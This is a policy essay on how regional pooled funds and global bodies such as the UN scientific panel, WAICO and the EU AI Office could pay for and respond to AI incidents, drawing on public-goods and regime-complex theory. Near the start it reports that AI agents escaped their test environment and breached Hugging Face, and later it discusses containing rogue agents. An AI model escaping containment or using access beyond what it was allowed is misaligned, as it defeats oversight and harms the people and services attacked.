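# Regional and global institutions for AI safety funding and incident response

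## What regional and global AI safety bodies do

Governments have begun to build international institutions to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some bring together neighbouring states, such as the members of the European Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Others are open to all countries, and several of these are within the United Nations. Between them, these institutions publish assessments, compare tests of AI systems, agree on formats for reporting failures and, in the EU's case, enforce a law. They mostly do not pay for damage caused by AI systems. A group of neighbouring states could fill that gap with a common fund to pay for emergencies, safety research or both.

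Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into the computers of a national health service. To respond, the government needs money, people who understand such systems, and information about what the agent is and who built it. A small state may have little of any of these, so it turns to a regional or global body.

In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey recounts how agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and how reports of similar behaviour by other companies' systems followed. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A government attacked in the same way might not have known during that week which developer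 to contact.

### Incidents, responses and funds

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm, including near misses. This wider definition is probably better for a reporting scheme, because much of what can be learned from an accident can also be learned from a near miss. A fund that compensates victims needs the narrower definition, or it will have to put a price on damage that never happened. A harder case for such a fund is an agent that has escaped but not yet caused harm. Containing it at that point may cost far less than repairing the damage later, so the fund's drafters may want to explicitly allow spending on early containment.

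Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and repairing the effects of an incident. Investigation is currently the weak part. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, complained that existing monitoring gives no "notion of causality", according to Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, called at the same event for standard definitions of incidents and accidents. These gaps matter for a fund because its members will argue over whether an AI system caused a loss. They will need a trigger, the condition that allows a response or payment to begin, that can be met before the cause is fully established.

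A regional pooled fund is money that states in one region commit jointly and release under common rules. Members may have already transferred some of it, known as paid-in capital, and pledged to pay the rest on demand. A global body is an institution that is open to states in all regions or claims to act for them. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Some of these institutes now have "security" in their names.

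Emergency response and safety research need different kinds of funding. A state rarely needs emergency response, but when it does, it needs help within hours or days, such as specialists who can read an agent's logs, replacements for compromised computers, and cash to keep a public service running while its systems are off. Money set aside for emergencies goes unspent between incidents. Research costs roughly the same every year, in salaries, computing time and test maintenance, and a programme that loses its funding for a year also loses people it cannot quickly rehire.

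Funding research and incident response from one account is risky. In quiet years, research will look like the obvious use for idle money, so the account may be empty when a serious incident occurs. A cautious board may instead hoard the money and lose researchers. But the evaluators who study dangerous AI behaviour in ordinary years are likely to be among the first people a government would call in an emergency, so there is a case for planning the two tasks together even if their budgets stay separate.

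### Who exists and what they can do

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is the oldest body in this field. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out a common format for incident reports, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt. A newer network links national AI safety institutes. China has promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, and Fudan University (2026) recorded seven more signatures on 31 July.

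The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and works under the EU's AI Act. The ASEAN AI Safety Network began with a declaration that ASEAN (2025) issued at its October summit in Kuala Lumpur. The African Union's continental AI strategy is a policy document with no staff of its own.

| Body | Members | Legal force | Budget | Staff | Power to act in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
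| OECD | 38 states | AI principles are not binding | AI share not confirmed | AI share not confirmed | None; collects and compares information |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine states and the EU | Voluntary | Not confirmed | Members' own institutes | None as a network |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports prescribe nothing | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | UN Secretariat support | None |
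| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with other participants | Discussion only | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | UN Secretariat support | None |
| WAICO | 36 signatories by 31 July 2026 | Treaty; entry into force not confirmed | Not confirmed | Secretariat; size not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| EU AI Office | 27 EU states | Binding EU law | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Can investigate providers of general-purpose models; the Commission can impose measures |
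| ASEAN AI Safety Network | ASEAN states | Political declaration | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| African Union AI strategy | 55 African Union states | Not binding | Not confirmed | None of its own | None |

"Not confirmed" means that the point needs to be checked against a primary source. The body may still have money, staff or powers.

The EU's AI Office is the clearest exception to the voluntary pattern. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to it. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. These powers over developers may stop the source of the harm, but they do not provide for sending specialists to a hospital in another country or paying for its new servers. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market,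 so it is open to dispute whether it covers an agent that escapes from a test.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). But the following month Finland and Estonia asked for "EU-level measures" to respond to serious AI incidents, in a letter described in Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The two positions are compatible if Virkkunen meant that the EU has enough legal authority, and Finland and Estonia meant that it needs more practical capacity, which a regional fund would help provide.

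### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies have the widest membership or audience of any on the list, so they are the natural candidates for a global partner. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. Their four-page founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), does not contain the word "incident".

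The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. IT-Online reported that the first members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The first members' term runs to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington.

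The Panel's task is to synthesize existing research in one annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It may also publish thematic briefs, set up working groups and consult outside experts, and it updates the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate does not allow it to demand a company's logs or send investigators to the scene of an incident. It also excludes military matters, which could be a problem when a government cannot tell whether an incident is an accident or an attack by another state.

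The Panel has moved quickly within those limits. In its preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, the Panel warned that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The first full report is due in 2027. In a subsequent report on AI agents, its first on a single theme, the Panel urged governments to add protections without waiting for science to explain exactly how incidents involving agents happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*. A region could reasonably cite that advice when it asks its finance ministries for money. During an emergency, the Panel could offer little beyond what its members had already written.

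The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups hear the Panel's report and discuss topics including safe AI, human rights and open-source software. The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Accounts of its size differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) puts it at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries.

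The product of the UN AI governance forum's latest session was an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs, released on 8 September. The next session is in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and its co-chairs must try to find common understandings on priorities for international governance. The General Assembly made no provision for an emergency session, a duty officer or a fund. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies universality as the forum's strength, but notes that so many governments find it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. That difficulty is tolerable in a yearly discussion but would be a much greater problem in a body that had to approve a response overnight.

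Funding is also limited. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources, and it invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly may also reconsider both bodies' terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, so a region that wrote either body into its fund's rules would be relying on an arrangement that could soon change.

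It is also unclear whether most governments want the UN to handle emergencies. IT-Online reports that in the written submissions before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* finds that states said little in their statements about a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace or security, and it identifies access to the technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments. The largest funding proposal on the UN side also focuses on capacity-building. Guterres (2026), the UN Secretary-General, has called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to build skills and computing capacity in developing countries. Such a fund might leave a poor state better prepared for an incident, but it is not meant to pay for the response.

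### Whether a regional AI incident fund exists

As of December 2026, one general web search and one news search, both in English, had found no regional fund dedicated to AI incidents. These searches could easily have missed a fund announced only in another language, or a budget line for AI within a wider cybersecurity or disaster fund. They are better evidence that no such fund is prominent than that none exists. Anyone planning to propose the first such fund should check the budgets of the main regional organisations before describing it as the first.

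Requests from governments and scientists in the autumn of 2026 point in the same direction. Besides the Finnish and Estonian letter, Calea Europeană describes a Hungarian paper that calls for a network of national contact points to use when a provider loses control of a model, and for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance granted in advance. That team is the closest thing to a pooled response capacity in the European discussion. EU leaders then held their first in-depth talks on AI in Dublin in November and agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027. The AI funding that the Commission's president described there, about €30 billion, was for large computing centres rather than these proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

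Outside Europe, the proposals are mainly about information and standards. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary pilot in which countries would exchange reports of AI failures and near misses, including those that users notice but developers do not. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) noted that Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where he raised it, promised expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. In October, around 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents. None of these proposals, as reported, includes a pooled fund to pay for a response.

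### How AI differs from finance and health

Much of the evidence on how regional funds work comes from fields that already had a strong global body. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has lent to governments in financial trouble since 1947. The World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948, and its director-general can declare an international health emergency under regulations that bind almost every state. Both have thousands of staff and procedures that governments have used and criticised for decades. Neighbouring countries that set up their own financial fund or health agency can therefore decide how far to rely on the global body's money, data and judgement.

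AI's global bodies are young and mostly voluntary, and the two UN bodies have no emergency role. Suppose a regional AI fund copied a rule from finance and released part of its money only after a global body had approved a programme for the country in trouble. As of December 2026, neither UN body could give that approval, so the country could not receive that part of the money. The regional fund would also have to provide for itself much of what a financial fund can get from the IMF, including people who can judge whether a request is justified.

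## Which tasks to pool within a region

A group of states that sets up a fund must decide what the fund is for before it can decide how large it should be. "Incident response" is too broad a purpose to settle this. Restarting a hospital's computers, sorting complaints from the public and reaching the company that built a rogue agent are separate tasks, and a region may be well placed to do one and badly placed to do another. The members can sort them in four steps:

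1. Split response and research into tasks small enough for one team to carry out.
2. Work out how the members' efforts combine in each task, because this determines whether extra money should go to the weakest member, the strongest or anyone.
3. Apply four tests, which concern the reach of the harm, local knowledge, access to AI developers and savings on scarce staff.
4. Give each task to the lowest level of government that can do it, and name a fallback if that level does not yet have the means.

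### How members' efforts combine

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from using. A published method for detecting deception in AI systems comes close. Emergency help is not a public good, because a specialist working in one ministry is unavailable to another, and a team can turn non-members away. In their study of regional public goods in developing countries, Arce and Sandler (2002) treat a crisis-management squad as a "club good", which members can finance by charging whoever calls it out. So outsiders can use a fund's published research for free, but they get its responders only if the fund agrees to send them.

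Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added cases in which only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts. Todd Sandler later applied these categories to regional problems, and Scott Barrett applied them to global ones. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n countries, and X is the amount of the good that all of them receive.

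When efforts add up, the total is X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. An incident database works roughly like this, because ten reports from one country and two from another make twelve. But some reports are more informative than others, so what Arce and Sandler call a weighted sum, in which some countries' contributions count for more than others', may be more accurate.

Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to his paper gives the weakest-link rule as X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). A dyke, for example, protects the land behind it only up to the height of its lowest point. If five countries link their health records, an AI agent that breaks into the least protected system may be able to reach the records of all five.

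Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest single contribution, max(x₁, …, xₙ). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives the example of an advance in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Once one laboratory has a method that works, weaker methods elsewhere add little.

Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 6 and 2. The region gets 18 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 10 under the best-shot rule. If the fund can pay for one more unit of effort, it can add that unit in any country under the sum rule. It should add it in the country at 2 under the weakest-link rule, and in the country at 10 under the best-shot rule. An equal split is often the easiest for a board to agree on, but it would waste two-thirds of the money under either of the last two rules.

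The rules also give countries different incentives to free ride, or leave the work to others. Suppose one more unit of the good is worth b to each of n identical countries, and a unit of effort costs c. Under the sum rule, an extra unit is worth nb to the group but only b to the country that provides it. If c lies between b and nb, no country makes the effort, although the group would gain from it. Under the weakest-link rule, all the countries have to raise their effort together, so each incurs c and gains b. Each member then gains whenever the group does, and a country that holds back lowers its own protection. Under the best-shot rule, one country's effort is enough, so every country has a reason to wait for another to act.

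Hirshleifer therefore concluded that the undersupply of a public good tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants choosing one after another, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. But the theory is about willingness to contribute, and a region's weakest member may be willing but lack the money or the engineers.

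Arce and Sandler point out that aid to a weak link gives the recipient a reason to do less itself, and they argue that the form of the aid matters. During the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire, a few donor countries sent medical staff and the rest sent cash, which made sense because only some donors were better than the local authorities at containing the virus. An AI fund faces the same choice between sending staff and sending money. A ministry that has never read an agent's logs probably needs someone with that experience, while one with good engineers may only need money for new servers.

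Arce and Sandler note that who pays for a good and who produces it are separate matters. Contributions to a pooled fund are always added together, even when the fund pays for a weakest-link task such as securing linked health records. Each member may hope that the others will pay, so pooling can bring back the free riding that the task itself would have discouraged. Binding contributions are one remedy.

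### Four tests for each task

The members should next ask whether the harm stops at the region's borders. If it does, the region can weigh all the costs and benefits itself, but often the harm spreads further. *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* (Yeoh and Tan, 2025) describes scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia that have adopted AI to automate their work. It puts the worldwide losses at $18–37 billion in 2023, but does not separate out the part due to AI. The victims are all over the world, but the centres are in Southeast Asia, so neighbouring governments have a task that no distant body could do for them.

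The next test is whether the task needs local language, law or presence. A regional body may not meet these needs. Most of Latin America could share Spanish-speaking staff, though Brazil would need Portuguese speakers. A team in Southeast Asia would need Khmer, Lao, Thai, Vietnamese and several other languages, and might save little by putting all the speakers in one office. Law is also mostly national, so a foreign specialist can advise a hospital but usually cannot seize a computer.

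Members also need to know whether the task requires access to models or developers that the region lacks. If it does, a larger budget will not be enough, because a company or another government must grant that access. Pooling may still improve the region's bargaining position. Yeoh and Tan argue that a bloc of 700 million people has a better chance in negotiations with large technology companies than its members have separately.

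Finally, sharing scarce staff can reduce the number a region needs. If six countries each need five specialists on call, they must employ thirty when working separately. If at most two of the countries are likely to need help at the same time, a shared team of ten is enough. The reduction is smaller if a single incident is likely to hit several members at once.

The table applies these tests to five tasks. "Frontier models" are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

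| Task | How efforts combine | Harm stops at the region's borders? | Needs local language, law or presence? | Needs access the region lacks? | Saves scarce staff? | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site help for a hit public agency | Best shot: one capable team | Often, for the damage to be repaired | Yes | Sometimes, for the developer's records | Yes | Regional team under national authority |
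| Triage of harms in local languages | Weakest link: a gap hides early cases | Not always | Yes | Rarely | Only where members share a language | National, with regional training and common categories |
| Evaluation of frontier models | Best shot | No | For local-language tests | Yes | Yes | Global or leading national institutes, with regional tests added |
| Contact with developers | Best shot: one working channel can serve all | No | Little | Yes | Yes | Regional contact point, connected to a global network |
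| Public incident database | Weighted sum | No | For collecting and checking reports | Partly, for incidents inside companies | Yes | Global format and records, with national collection and regional checking |

These entries are judgements, and some would differ by region. The EU already has legal powers over developers, so it needs less help with access than the African Union does. A region that contains a major developer could also do more of the evaluation itself.

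A region is probably most likely to pool too much of the work on the database. A regional database that used its own definitions instead of the OECD's common format would make reports harder to compare. The region can add more by finding cases that an English-language database would miss, translating them and removing duplicates. Similarly, a region with little access to frontier models could test whether safeguards that work in English also work in its own languages, but it should not duplicate a leading institute's general tests.

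### The case for the lowest capable level

The last step of the procedure rests on subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level able to do a job should do it. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The people whom a public good affects should decide how much of it to supply. Arce and Sandler explain that if the deciding body is too large, some of its members pay for something they do not use, and if it is too small, it ignores the benefits to outsiders and supplies too little.
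2. People close to a problem usually understand it better. *A Principled Account of AMR Global Governance*, which is about resistance to antimicrobial drugs, makes this point about local knowledge of disease and medical culture.
3. Every additional party makes agreement slower and more expensive.
4. A higher level should step in only when a lower one cannot cope, and should then help without taking over. *Justice and responsibility in climate change adaptation research* describes this as a combination of non-abandonment, non-absorption and coordination, with help often given on explicit request.

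If all four hold, each task belongs at the lowest level that can perform it, and higher levels owe that level support.

The premise about local knowledge is the weakest one for AI. A hospital's staff know its computers and its patients, but they may know nothing about the agent that has attacked them. The rule for moving a task upwards also needs adjusting. *A Principled Account of AMR Global Governance* would delegate a task to a higher level once local capacity has proved insufficient. In an AI emergency, that might not be clear until a hospital has already closed. Members would do better to test their capacity in drills and agree beforehand which tasks they will hand over.

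One objection is that advanced AI does not fit this scheme. An AI agent can cause harm in any country with an internet connection, but the companies able to change or withdraw the model behind it are in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China. A region that only uses AI could therefore remain exposed however well it managed its own affairs.

This objection is a good argument against relying on a region to prevent the most serious risks. It does not refute subsidiarity, because the first premise already favours global decisions on risks that affect everyone. It also does not change who should restore a hospital's records or take a complaint in Lao. But it means that regional money has limited effect on the source of the harm, and a fund's founders should tell finance ministries this when asking for contributions.

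Blomquist and colleagues give a partly different answer, arguing that safety rules often begin locally and spread. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards, and aviation and food safety followed similar paths. They suggest that national and regional arrangements for AI could likewise become building blocks for global ones.

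The comparison is encouraging but may not apply well to AI. A reactor stays where it was built, and regulators had years to turn the lessons of one accident into rules for other reactors. An AI developer can release a new model worldwide in a day. Developers can also move to places with lighter rules, as Blomquist and colleagues themselves point out. The local-first path therefore looks more promising for response procedures, which one region can copy from another, than for limits on dangerous models.

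Their warning about responsibility seems more useful to a fund. If everyone is responsible for AI safety, the companies and governments with the most control over it may escape some of the blame. A regional fund could have the same effect if its members routinely paid for damage that a developer should have prevented. The fund's rules could reduce this problem by preserving members' right to recover costs from the developer.

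A region may also be the right size for a task but bad at organising it. Sandler (2006), in *Regional public goods and international organizations*, finds that regional public goods face many obstacles that national and global ones do not. Arce and Sandler list several, including the absence of a leading country, rivalry between neighbours and donors' preference for helping individual states. They cite a 1999 study in which programmes not allocated to a particular country made up only 7.4 per cent of aid to Africa, 3.8 per cent to Asia and 2.3 per cent to the Americas. These figures are old, so a fund that depends on donors should check whether the pattern persists.

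Global cooperation is not dependable either. Club de Madrid's *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026) argues that the postwar system made cooperation between states the default and that this expectation is now being reversed. The procedure therefore needs a fallback. For instance, a single global channel might work best for contact with developers, but no global body is ready to run one in an emergency, so a region has good reason to set up its own and connect it to a global channel later.

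### What regions could do now

The most direct evidence on which tasks are politically feasible comes from *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (2026), a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed diplomats, officials, technical experts and others. Respondents considered capacity-building, incident reporting and shared terms for risks the most feasible areas for cooperation. They put sharing details of advanced models and access to computing power among the least feasible.

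The pattern is plausible. Blomquist and colleagues count incident response protocols, documentation standards and monitoring tools among the safety measures that can be separated from work on making AI more capable. Governments and companies can share these without giving rivals much of an advantage. Research on aligning advanced models with human intentions is harder to separate, so they have more reason to keep it to themselves.

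The survey is weak evidence, since its general part had only 17 respondents and companies were underrepresented. It also asked about cooperation on AI risks in general, so a respondent who thought incident reporting feasible may have had a global scheme in mind. Several experts said in the interviews that they wanted a dedicated UN body.

Research on Southeast Asia supports a similar list of tasks. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, draws on six roundtables. It recommends that ASEAN's members make their approaches compatible without imposing uniform rules, and cooperate on capacity-building, research and catastrophic risks. It also points to multilingual language models and to open-source safety tools suited to local cultures. Yeoh and Tan favour cooperation on capacity-building,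 incident monitoring and data sharing. Jun-E Tan also contributed to the Brookings report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Chua and colleagues describe the region's diversity as both an advantage and a problem. Yeoh and Tan report that Singapore regularly leads rankings of governments' readiness for AI, while Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia are still working on basic digital services and internet connections. For weakest-link tasks, a fund would have to spend most in the countries that can contribute least. For best-shot tasks, it might spend most in Singapore, which would be harder to explain to the other members. A fund that does both kinds of work could at least point to a benefit for each member.

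Latin America is an example of a region with no agreed place to begin. In the survey by Ebner and colleagues, 77.8 per cent of Latin American respondents saw the lack of a regional AI framework as a constraint. When asked which institution should lead, most split almost evenly between CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. More than half (55.6 per cent) rated the chance of meaningful convergence on AI standards within two to three years at 2 out of 5. These percentages are consistent with a group of nine people, in which seven would be 77.8 per cent, so they are better read as a few informed opinions than as a measure of views across the region.

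The interviewees also disagreed. One thought the lack of a strong framework might provide useful flexibility. Another doubted that regional coordination on regulation would happen at all and preferred to centralise the work in the UN. Ebner and colleagues recommend starting with non-binding instruments and suggest that Latin America look to the African Union's continental AI strategy as an example. However, they had great difficulty finding African experts to interview, and a strategy is weak evidence that a region can respond to an incident.

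Non-binding instruments would be enough for some of the tasks in the table. Governments can adopt common risk terms or train officials together without first choosing between CEPAL and Mercosur. But a pooled fund needs an institution to hold the money, employ the responders and be accountable for both.

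## Whether to complement, rival or defer to a global body

Whichever institution holds a regional fund's money, global bodies will be working on some of the same problems. The fund's members have to decide how far to rely on those bodies and how much control to give them in return. They can choose among four relations:

- An independent rival does the same work as the global body and competes with it for members, money or influence.
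- An independent complement does work that the global body leaves undone. The two exchange information, but neither needs the other's approval.
- A linked fund makes part of its money depend on a programme or decision of the global body. A member can draw the rest, the de-linked portion, without that body.
- A regional branch belongs to the global body and spends under its rules.

| Relation | Who decides | Who pays | If the two disagree | Main advantage | Main drawback |
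|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rival | Regional board | Members | Each acts on its own view, and states choose which to follow | Members keep control and gain bargaining power | The region must build every skill itself |
| Independent complement | Regional board | Members, while the global body pays for its own work | Each acts on its own view but shares its evidence | Members keep control without paying for everything | Neither can make the other do its part |
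| Linked fund | Regional board for the de-linked portion; both bodies for the rest | Members, perhaps alongside global money | The linked money stays in the fund | The fund can borrow the global body's expertise | Delay or bias at the global body holds up help |
| Regional branch | Global body | Global budget, perhaps with regional gifts | Headquarters prevails | One set of rules and staff | Neighbours lose control and may stop contributing |

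Suppose a member asks for $50 million after its hospital computers fail. The regional board believes an AI agent caused the failure, but the global body considers the evidence too weak. A rival or a complement could pay the full $50 million. A linked fund with a 30 per cent de-linked portion could pay $15 million, and the other $35 million would have to wait. A regional branch could pay nothing until headquarters changed its mind.

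The global body might be right, in which case the independent fund would have spent $50 million on an ordinary computer fault. So a link is worth having if the global body judges such cases better than the region does, and quickly enough to be useful. No global body judges them yet, but a fund's founders could write a link into its rules without naming a partner and let the members activate it by a vote once some body has performed well in drills. The de-linked portion would be 100 per cent until that vote.

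The members do not need the same relationship with a global body for every task. A fund could pay for emergencies independently while its research programme adopted the global body's test methods. The members should also expect outsiders to dispute how they describe the relationship. Japan presented its 1997 proposal for an Asian Monetary Fund as a way to help the IMF, but the United States saw it as a rival.

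### What theories of overlapping institutions predict

Political scientists have several theories about how institutions with overlapping work behave. None of the theories below is about AI incident funds, so the predictions for such funds are inferences.

In a 2004 study of the rules on plant genetic resources, Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. Negotiators in a regime complex have to work around rules that already exist elsewhere. States take their proposals to whichever forum is likely to favour them, and they often leave contradictions between agreements to be sorted out in practice.

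AI governance seems to fit this description. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a June 2026 draft by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, cites a 2025 mapping of more than a hundred AI governance institutions by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg. They found no hierarchy among the institutions, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of functions.

The theory predicts that a government needing money after an incident will apply to several sources and prefer the one with the fewest conditions. Negotiators will have avoided settling who should pay for what, so disputes over this will probably come up during the first large claim. Overlap should do less harm in research, because two funders can support the same laboratory without contradicting each other, although they may pay for the same test twice or promote incompatible methods. If the members make no deliberate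 choice, their fund will probably end up as a loosely coordinated complement to the global body. The theory does little to explain why a region would choose to create a rival or a branch instead.

In 2014, Julia Morse and Robert Keohane proposed an explanation of rivalry that they call competitive regime creation, in which states dissatisfied with an institution build a new one to challenge its rules or practices. States can do this only if they have failed to get what they want from the existing institution and are able to create an alternative.

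Under this theory, a regional incident fund founded now would not be a rival, because there is no global incident fund for the region to be dissatisfied with. It could become a rival later if a global body took on emergency payments and then refused a claim that the region thought was justified. There are already grounds for complaint in research. Guey and colleagues classify the network of AI safety institutes as a body that admits members by their shared values, and a country outside it may have little influence over how its members test models. The theory therefore predicts rival research programmes sooner than rival emergency funds.

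Tyler Pratt's 2018 study of deference (accepting another institution's rules, findings or lead) covered more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring from international organisations. Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to concentrate on separate parts of the issue, which suggests a division of labour. However, organisations with weaker member states also tended to defer to those with more powerful members.

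A regional fund might defer to a global body as a division of labour or only because it has less power. In an AI incident, either motive would lead it to accept the global body's findings about how an agent works, since powerful countries have most of the people with access to advanced models. Under a division of labour, the global body should also accept the region's findings on local facts, such as how long a hospital was closed, whereas if deference is only a result of power, the region will do all of it. Founders could find out which they are being offered by asking for recognition in both directions. In research, they could ask whether leading institutes that expect the region to use their safety tests would also use the region's tests in Khmer or Swahili.

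Phillip Lipscy's theory is about how easily new institutions can enter a policy area. Entry is hard if a new institution needs a lot of money or expertise, or if it is of little use until most states have joined. He mainly compares the World Bank, which has many competitors in development lending, with the IMF, which has far fewer in crisis lending. An institution with competitors has to be more willing to give dissatisfied members a greater say, because they can credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

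Incident funding pays for some tasks that are easy to set up regionally and others that are hard. Any group of states can open an account and send money to a member whose hospital is closed. A team that can contain an AI agent is much harder to create, because it needs scarce specialists and the cooperation of developers, who would probably rather deal with one contact point than twenty. In research, a region can easily start a grant programme for local-language tests, but few regions could set up a full programme for evaluating frontier models.

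Lipscy's theory predicts many competing sources of cash and small grants, but few competing response teams or frontier evaluators. The first global body to do incident response or frontier evaluation well might keep its position for decades and have little reason to share control. Regions therefore have reason to negotiate its voting and access rules before it starts work. They also have reason to keep a small team of their own, because a region with no alternative has little bargaining power.

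### One framework or several

These theories mostly describe what states tend to do. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined whether several AI institutions would be better than one. In their account, a central body could have more political weight and spare governments the cost of attending many forums. But it could also be slow and brittle, and if it tried to include everyone, its members might only be able to agree on weak commitments. Guey and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that fragmentation has drawbacks but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. A badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation if governments were stuck with it.

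World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the case for one framework centred on the UN. A Chinese researcher, Zeng Yi, and a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, led the programme behind it. The argument has three premises:

1. Data, models and their effects cross borders, so no country can escape the risks.
2. Rules made by one country or region struggle to constrain AI effectively.
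3. Countries differ in their capacity and priorities, and the resulting fragmentation obstructs cooperation.

From these, it concludes that the world needs a common system with broad agreement and clear responsibilities.

World Internet Conference cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024 as evidence of urgency. The data come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the rise probably reflects greater press interest. In any case, a rise in incidents shows that somebody needs more capacity to deal with them, but that could be a region rather than a global body. The second premise matters most, but it supports global rules for developers more than global control of repairs.

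*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, makes the case for regional forums. It examines 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024, of which 99 came from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and 71 from the G20 group of major economies. A language model did the first round of thematic coding. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections among them.

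Turobov and colleagues found that all four forums prioritized the same ten themes, despite their different members and methods. They call this functional equivalence, meaning that institutions can reach similar results by different means. To reduce bias in AI systems, for instance, APEC uses supervised trials of new products and policies, while the African Union commits to data that represent African cultures. Turobov and colleagues conclude that governments can cooperate without adopting identical rules, and that they do better to start from shared problems than from abstract principles.

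This is useful but indirect support for a regional fund. The ten themes include education, gender equality, work and climate policy, but not AI safety or incident response. Policy documents are also better evidence of what governments want to do than of what works. The G20 is not a regional body, and APEC's members are on both sides of the Pacific and produce 62 per cent of the world's output, so part of the evidence concerns forums quite unlike a group of neighbours with a common fund.

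Functional equivalence also has limits in an emergency. Two regions can hire responders under different contracts and still restore hospitals equally well, but they need a common format for incident reports, such as the OECD's, to check whether they have seen the same agent.

### Testing the arguments for and against a single body

Much of this dispute depends on five claims, which do not apply equally to emergencies and research.

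The first claim, that several bodies duplicate each other's work, is plausible because AI institutions have little division of labor. Duplication is most wasteful in administration and in general tests of the same model, but it can be useful in emergencies. If a global body and a regional fund each employ ten responders, the overlap may look wasteful in a quiet year, but an incident that needs fifteen people would overwhelm either team alone. Some repetition is also useful in research, since a second laboratory may find a mistake in the first one's test.

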